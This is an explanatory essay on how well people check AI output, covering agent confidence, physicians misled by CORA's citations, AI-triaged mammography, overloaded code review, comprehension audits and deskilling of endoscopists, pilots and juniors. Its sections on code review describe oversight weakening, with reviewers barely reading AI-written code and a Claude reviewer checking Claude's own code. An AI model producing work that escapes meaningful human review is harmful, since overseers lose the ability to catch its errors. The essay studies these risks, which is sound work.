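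An agent's stated confidence can help the partner choose which drafts to check only if it is higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails. This property is called discrimination. It differs from calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the success rate. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time and always reports 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which drafts are more likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues also found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent's own confidence is therefore still a poor guide to where the faults are in open-ended work.

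The researchers measured whether whole tasks succeeded, not how a mistake at one step affected the next, so their results do not show how often errors spread. They also argue that reliability matters less when a person approves the output before it takes effect. This depends on how well that person catches failures.

### When checking worked

People caught more errors when they had information that the AI lacked. Contextual information helped Agarwal's radiologists, while the AI's predictions did not, and the bird-watchers did well because they could recognise birds that the AI could not. But having such information is not enough. Skitka's students often did not look at accurate gauges that were on the same screen as the wrong instructions. The partner in the consulting firm might know that the ministry changed its eligibility rules last year and notice that the draft describes the old ones.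 As AI systems gain access to more of a firm's documents and correspondence, partners will less often know something that the AI does not.

Two studies give little support for having people form an opinion before they see the AI's. In Chanda's study, the physicians all answered before seeing CORA's answer, and when they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 65 per cent of the time. But no group saw CORA's answer first, so the study cannot show whether answering first helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tried both orders. Physicians made better diagnoses with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but they did not clearly beat the AI working alone in either case.

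A first opinion can still be useful if the firm writes it down and compares it with the AI's. In Chanda's experiment, exactly one of the two opinions was right in 219 of the 736 decisions, including 48 of the 92 that CORA got wrong. If a third person had looked at every disagreement and always chosen correctly, at least 94 per cent of the final answers would have been right, compared with 88 per cent for CORA alone. That person would need very good judgment, because CORA was right in the other 171 cases and siding with the physician too often would make the results worse.

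People also check better when the output is easy to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to confirm independently. Citations are supposed to make checking easier, and in Chanda's experiment they were informative. CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most physicians who rated its sources thought at least one supported its answer, and on 66 per cent of the others.

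The same citations made CORA's errors more persuasive. When CORA was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician abandoned that answer in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 2 of 25 where none did. Physicians who already found CORA convincing may have judged its sources more favorably, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference. Checking references works well for catching invented sources, like those in the Deloitte report, but misused sources are harder to catch this way because judging whether a genuine guideline supports a particular diagnosis takes expertise.

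Quick feedback makes it easier to learn when to trust an AI. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants were told the right answer after each question, and within a few rounds they had adjusted their reliance on a language model to match its accuracy. Such quick, clear feedback may be rare outside the laboratory, since people who act on financial or career advice may wait a long time to learn whether it was good. The partner faces a similar delay, because a ministry that bases a policy on a faulty report may take years to discover the fault, and may never tell the firm.

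## What happens to reviewers' time and skill

How many errors the partner catches next year will depend on how many drafts arrive and whether the partner can still judge them. If the focus effect holds, people will spend the hours freed by automation on doing the remaining steps better. In Swedish breast screening, reviewers had much less to do and the results didn't get worse, but in software, AI has given reviewers far more to do.

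### One reader or two

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the women for whom one reader was enough. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

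Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table adds the number of cancers found at screening, from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the reading workload, from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

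| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists (standard screening = 100) | 56 | 100 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, 1.5 per cent of each group had a false positive.

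With two readers each, 1,000 women need 2,000 readings. A cut of 44 per cent leaves 1,120, so only about 120 women still had a second reader. Those women probably had most of the cancers. In Norwegian screening data, version 1.7 of an AI model, the version number used in MASAI, assigned 87 per cent of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. If the same was true in Sweden, screening found cancer in about one in 22 women with a score of 10, compared with roughly one in 1,000 of the rest.

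The difference in interval cancers, 82 with AI and 93 without, could easily be due to chance, though Lund University announced fewer missed cancers in its headline. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it did, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, and the statistical range allows a fall of at most about 0.6. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have come to light more than two years later, or never. Finding them early can save lives if they are dangerous, but any harmless ones will be treated needlessly. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the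 lymph nodes.

### Why screening suits partial automation

MASAI is a success for partial automation because radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings, found more cancers and raised no more false alarms. However, it does not test the focus effect, because its workload figure counts readings, not minutes. Radiologists working the same hours could have spent 79 per cent longer on each reading, but the figure does not show whether they did. Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply, so hospitals have good reason to use the freed time for other patients.

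Two features of breast screening made this result easier to achieve. The number of scans depends on how many women are aged 40 to 74, and AI does not increase that number. The hospitals also started with two readers for every scan. A consulting firm with one partner reading each report has no second reader to remove, so the same saving would leave some reports with no reader.

The radiologist also looks at the original image, which is the same whether or not software has scored it. The partner sees only the AI system's draft, and a mistake in an early step may not show there. It is also harder to sort risky work from safe work in open-ended research than in mammography. A mammogram is a standard image with one main question to answer, and the software's scores separated risky scans from safe ones very well. In open-ended research, AI agents' confidence in their own work was a poor guide to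 errors.

Hospitals also discover many of breast screening's mistakes within two years, when they diagnose the cancers it missed. A firm that cut back on checking its reports might never discover what it had missed. The radiologists in MASAI had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI, so the trial cannot show how well people who learn with AI will read them.

### More code than people can read

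The amount of code to review can grow quickly. According to Infobae's report on Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, the AI model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. To finish in an hour, the engineer would have to read in 80 seconds what used to take an hour.

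Lines of code are a crude measure of what needs checking, but only an enormous correction would close that gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in 2026 that human review had become the constraint at Anthropic. The company has also automated part of the review. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes a Claude reviewer that examines every proposed change, although it may share some blind spots with the Claude model that wrote the code.

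Reviewers' comments on open-source projects are public, so we can see how people review code under this pressure. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 per cent. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before, but the number of comments they made per 1,000 lines of those changes fell to 46 per cent of its 2024 level. For changes that did show signs of AI use, it fell to 36 per cent.

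This is roughly what would happen if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention. Each contributor produces 2.8 times as much code as in 2024, and each line receives 36 to 46 per cent as many comments, so the total number of comments per contributor is between unchanged and 30 per cent higher. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with pooled averages. Fewer comments per line might also mean that the code has improved, or that an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious problems.

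People often did not review the code at all where automation was heaviest. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at accounts that use automation tools to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30 per cent by 2026. Counting only projects that were active throughout, the 2026 figure was about 40 per cent.

### Queues and bugs

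Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) has data on what happens after code is written. Faros, which sells software that monitors engineering teams, analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers. It compared the two quarters in which each team used AI least with the two in which that team used it most.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Code changes accepted per developer | +16% |
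| Average size of a change | +51% |
| Changes each developer works on in a day | +67% |
| Median wait for a first review | +157% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Bugs per change | +29% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Incidents per change | +243% |

The focus effect requires developers to concentrate on fewer changes. In the third row, AI took over much of the writing, but developers divided their attention among more changes.

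Time in review includes time when nobody is looking at the code, so a fivefold increase does not mean that reviewers read five times as carefully. A small rise in volume can produce a delay of this size. In a standard model of a queue, where work arrives at random and the time each review takes also varies randomly, the average time from arrival to completion is:

1 / (reviews the team can do per day − changes that arrive per day)

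If a team can review 10 changes a day and 8 arrive, each takes half a day on average, including the wait. If 9.6 arrive, which is 20 per cent more, each takes two and a half days. If changes also grow by 51 per cent and take proportionally longer to review, the team can review only 6.6 a day, which is fewer than even the original 8. The queue then keeps growing until the team adds reviewers, reads less carefully or skips some reviews.

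Faros reports that 31 per cent more changes went through without review by a person or an AI agent. It does not give the starting level, so the increase could be from 3 to 4 per cent of changes or from 30 to 39 per cent. If the figure is a count rather than a share, growth in the number of accepted changes accounts for about half of the increase.

In the report's figures, bugs per change rose by 29 per cent while the average change grew by 51 per cent, so there may have been about 15 per cent fewer bugs per line. That leaves room to doubt the report's conclusion that AI has made code worse. Users still encounter more bugs because developers produce so much more code. As with the consulting firm that sends out ten times as many reports, total failures can rise even when each unit of work becomes more reliable.

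The figures for incidents (failures in software that people are using) are inconsistent. A 58 per cent rise in incidents per month and a more than threefold rise in incidents per change would mean that the number of changes fell by over half, yet developers had more changes accepted. The two figures probably come from different sets of teams, and the smaller one is safer to rely on. The study also had no comparison group, so anything else that changed at these companies over the two years could have contributed to the rise.

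Some reviewers have stopped trying to keep up. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They propose that AI companies hold comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody could explain it adequately, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it.

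The auditors could work from a sample. If the people responsible could not explain one piece of work in ten, auditing 22 randomly chosen pieces would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such case. A trial of that size would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. No leading AI company has tried this, so nobody knows how often engineers would fail. An audit also checks only whether people understand the work, and someone who understands a program well can still miss a bug in it.

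### Endoscopists on days without AI

Even reviewers with plenty of time may get worse at work they no longer do alone. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well endoscopists who regularly used such a system did without it.

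Four Polish centres introduced the AI system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

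Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before they started using AI and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Rogelberg (2025) reported that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and thought overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

The most serious objection is that the centres became much busier. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors may have hurried, and the patients may have been different. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,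 considers this an important omission because inspection time can strongly affect how much doctors find. The apparent loss of skill may therefore be partly due to doctors having less time for each examination.

The results on days with AI add to this doubt. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients on those days, also below the 28.4 per cent they had found before they had AI. A change in patients or workload would lower detection with or without AI, but so could lost skill, if the AI made up for only part of the loss.

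The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Detection fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent for the five women among the endoscopists, and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent for the 14 men. The five women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. Some of this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

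Another objection is that the decline is real but not necessarily harmful. In a published response to the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists may shift their attention from spotting growths to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. But the decline appeared when the Polish doctors were working without AI, so any such shift in attention had persisted when they had to spot growths themselves.

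Three months is also a short time for doctors who average nearly 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. If AI caused the decline, they may have become less watchful rather than less skilled. This matters to hospitals because watchfulness might return within days of removing the AI, while lost skill would need retraining.

### Two studies that found no decline

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested how endoscopists perform after AI is taken away. Thirteen endoscopists did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

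| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did no better with the AI and showed no clear decline after it was removed. Their true detection rate after removal could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 31 per cent, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, there was no sign that they kept the improvement.

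The trial was not randomised, and the phases always came in the same order, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), makes that explanation less convincing. One hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, so its doctors also worked both with and without it. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors can improve a great deal in three years, which could have hidden a small loss, but alternating between working with and without AI does not always make people worse.

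Whether a decline matters also depends on how often the AI is unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same device raised detection by a fifth. If AI raised detection by that much, from 28.4 to 34.1 per cent, while detection without it fell to 22.4 per cent, patients would benefit overall as long as the AI was on for more than about half of colonoscopies. But if detection with AI were only 25.3 per cent, as it was in Poland, patients would be worse off however often it was on.

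Evidence on how much AI helps in ordinary practice is mixed. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals, which found that AI raised detection at every skill level. Zhou's own hospital tried AI for three months, saw no significant difference and stopped using it.

### What pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. In that study, airline pilots with less recent practice at flying by hand flew less precisely in a simulator. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of practice from other differences between the pilots, but the result fits Bainbridge's warning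 that operators who only watch may become beginners again.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that the physical skill of flying had lasted better than the thinking that went with it. Even pilots who said they seldom flew by hand could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments.

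If the same is true of office work, a partner might still write a good section of a report but have lost the habit of asking whether a figure is plausible. The firm would have to test that habit separately from writing, for example by hiding an implausible figure in a draft.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. But if AI raises detection from 28.4 to 34.1 per cent, turning it off for one colonoscopy in ten means that about one patient in 175 leaves with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. Practising on simulators avoids these missed adenomas, though simulators may be less realistic.

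### Where the next reviewers come from

People who already have a skill can practise to keep it, but the next generation has to acquire it first, often by doing the kind of work that AI now does. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), the economist Jason Furman describes doing such work as a junior member of the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton and later chairing the council under President Obama.

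The council has about 35 staff. Furman believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did when he ran it. He also thinks AI could do 95 per cent of the job he had as a junior staffer, which was mostly writing short analyses, tracking economic data and drafting reports and speeches. The chair's job is safer because it consists largely of meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress.

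Furman stresses that the risk depends on tasks rather than seniority. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, run meetings and build coalitions, so he thinks most of them are safer than even some senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers. But he also writes that he would not be the person he is today without his first job and the mentorship he received there. The 95 per cent figure covers the work he produced but not the training he received, which may have been more valuable.

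Employment data give some reason for concern. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. They used payroll records and adjusted for changes that affected whole firms. But technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which may have hurt junior programmers regardless of AI. The figures also don't measure whether the young people who found jobs were learning less.

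Experiments on learning give more direct evidence. Bodkin and colleagues quote randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Developers who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who did not, and on average they were not significantly faster. Reviewers of AI-written code need the last two of those skills. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists did better. AI improved their results while it was on and did not worsen them afterwards, but they too learned nothing measurable from it.

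A shortage of reviewers could take many years to appear. Suppose a consulting firm has ten partners who each stay for 20 years, so it needs a new one every two years. Only one junior in five becomes good enough to be a partner, after eight years of training, so the firm has to hire five juniors every two years. If AI takes over most of the juniors' work and the firm hires only one every two years, the number of partners stays at ten for the first eight years because earlier recruits are still being promoted. After that, the firm gains one partner every ten years and loses one every two. Eighteen years after cutting its hiring, it has six partners.

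By then AI may be able to do the partners' work too, in which case the firm will have saved money by not training people it no longer needs. But if AI improves faster at drafting than at catching its own mistakes, the six partners will have far more to check than the original ten did. The firm has to decide whether to train juniors long before it knows which will happen. Other firms' choices affect it too, because a junior it trains can leave for a competitor that trains nobody.

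The firm could still train juniors by having them write some sections without AI and compare their versions with the AI's, or by having them search for planted mistakes. Clients used to pay for much of juniors' training, because the juniors' searches and drafts went into the reports. Once AI can produce the same drafts for a few dollars, the firm has to pay for the training.
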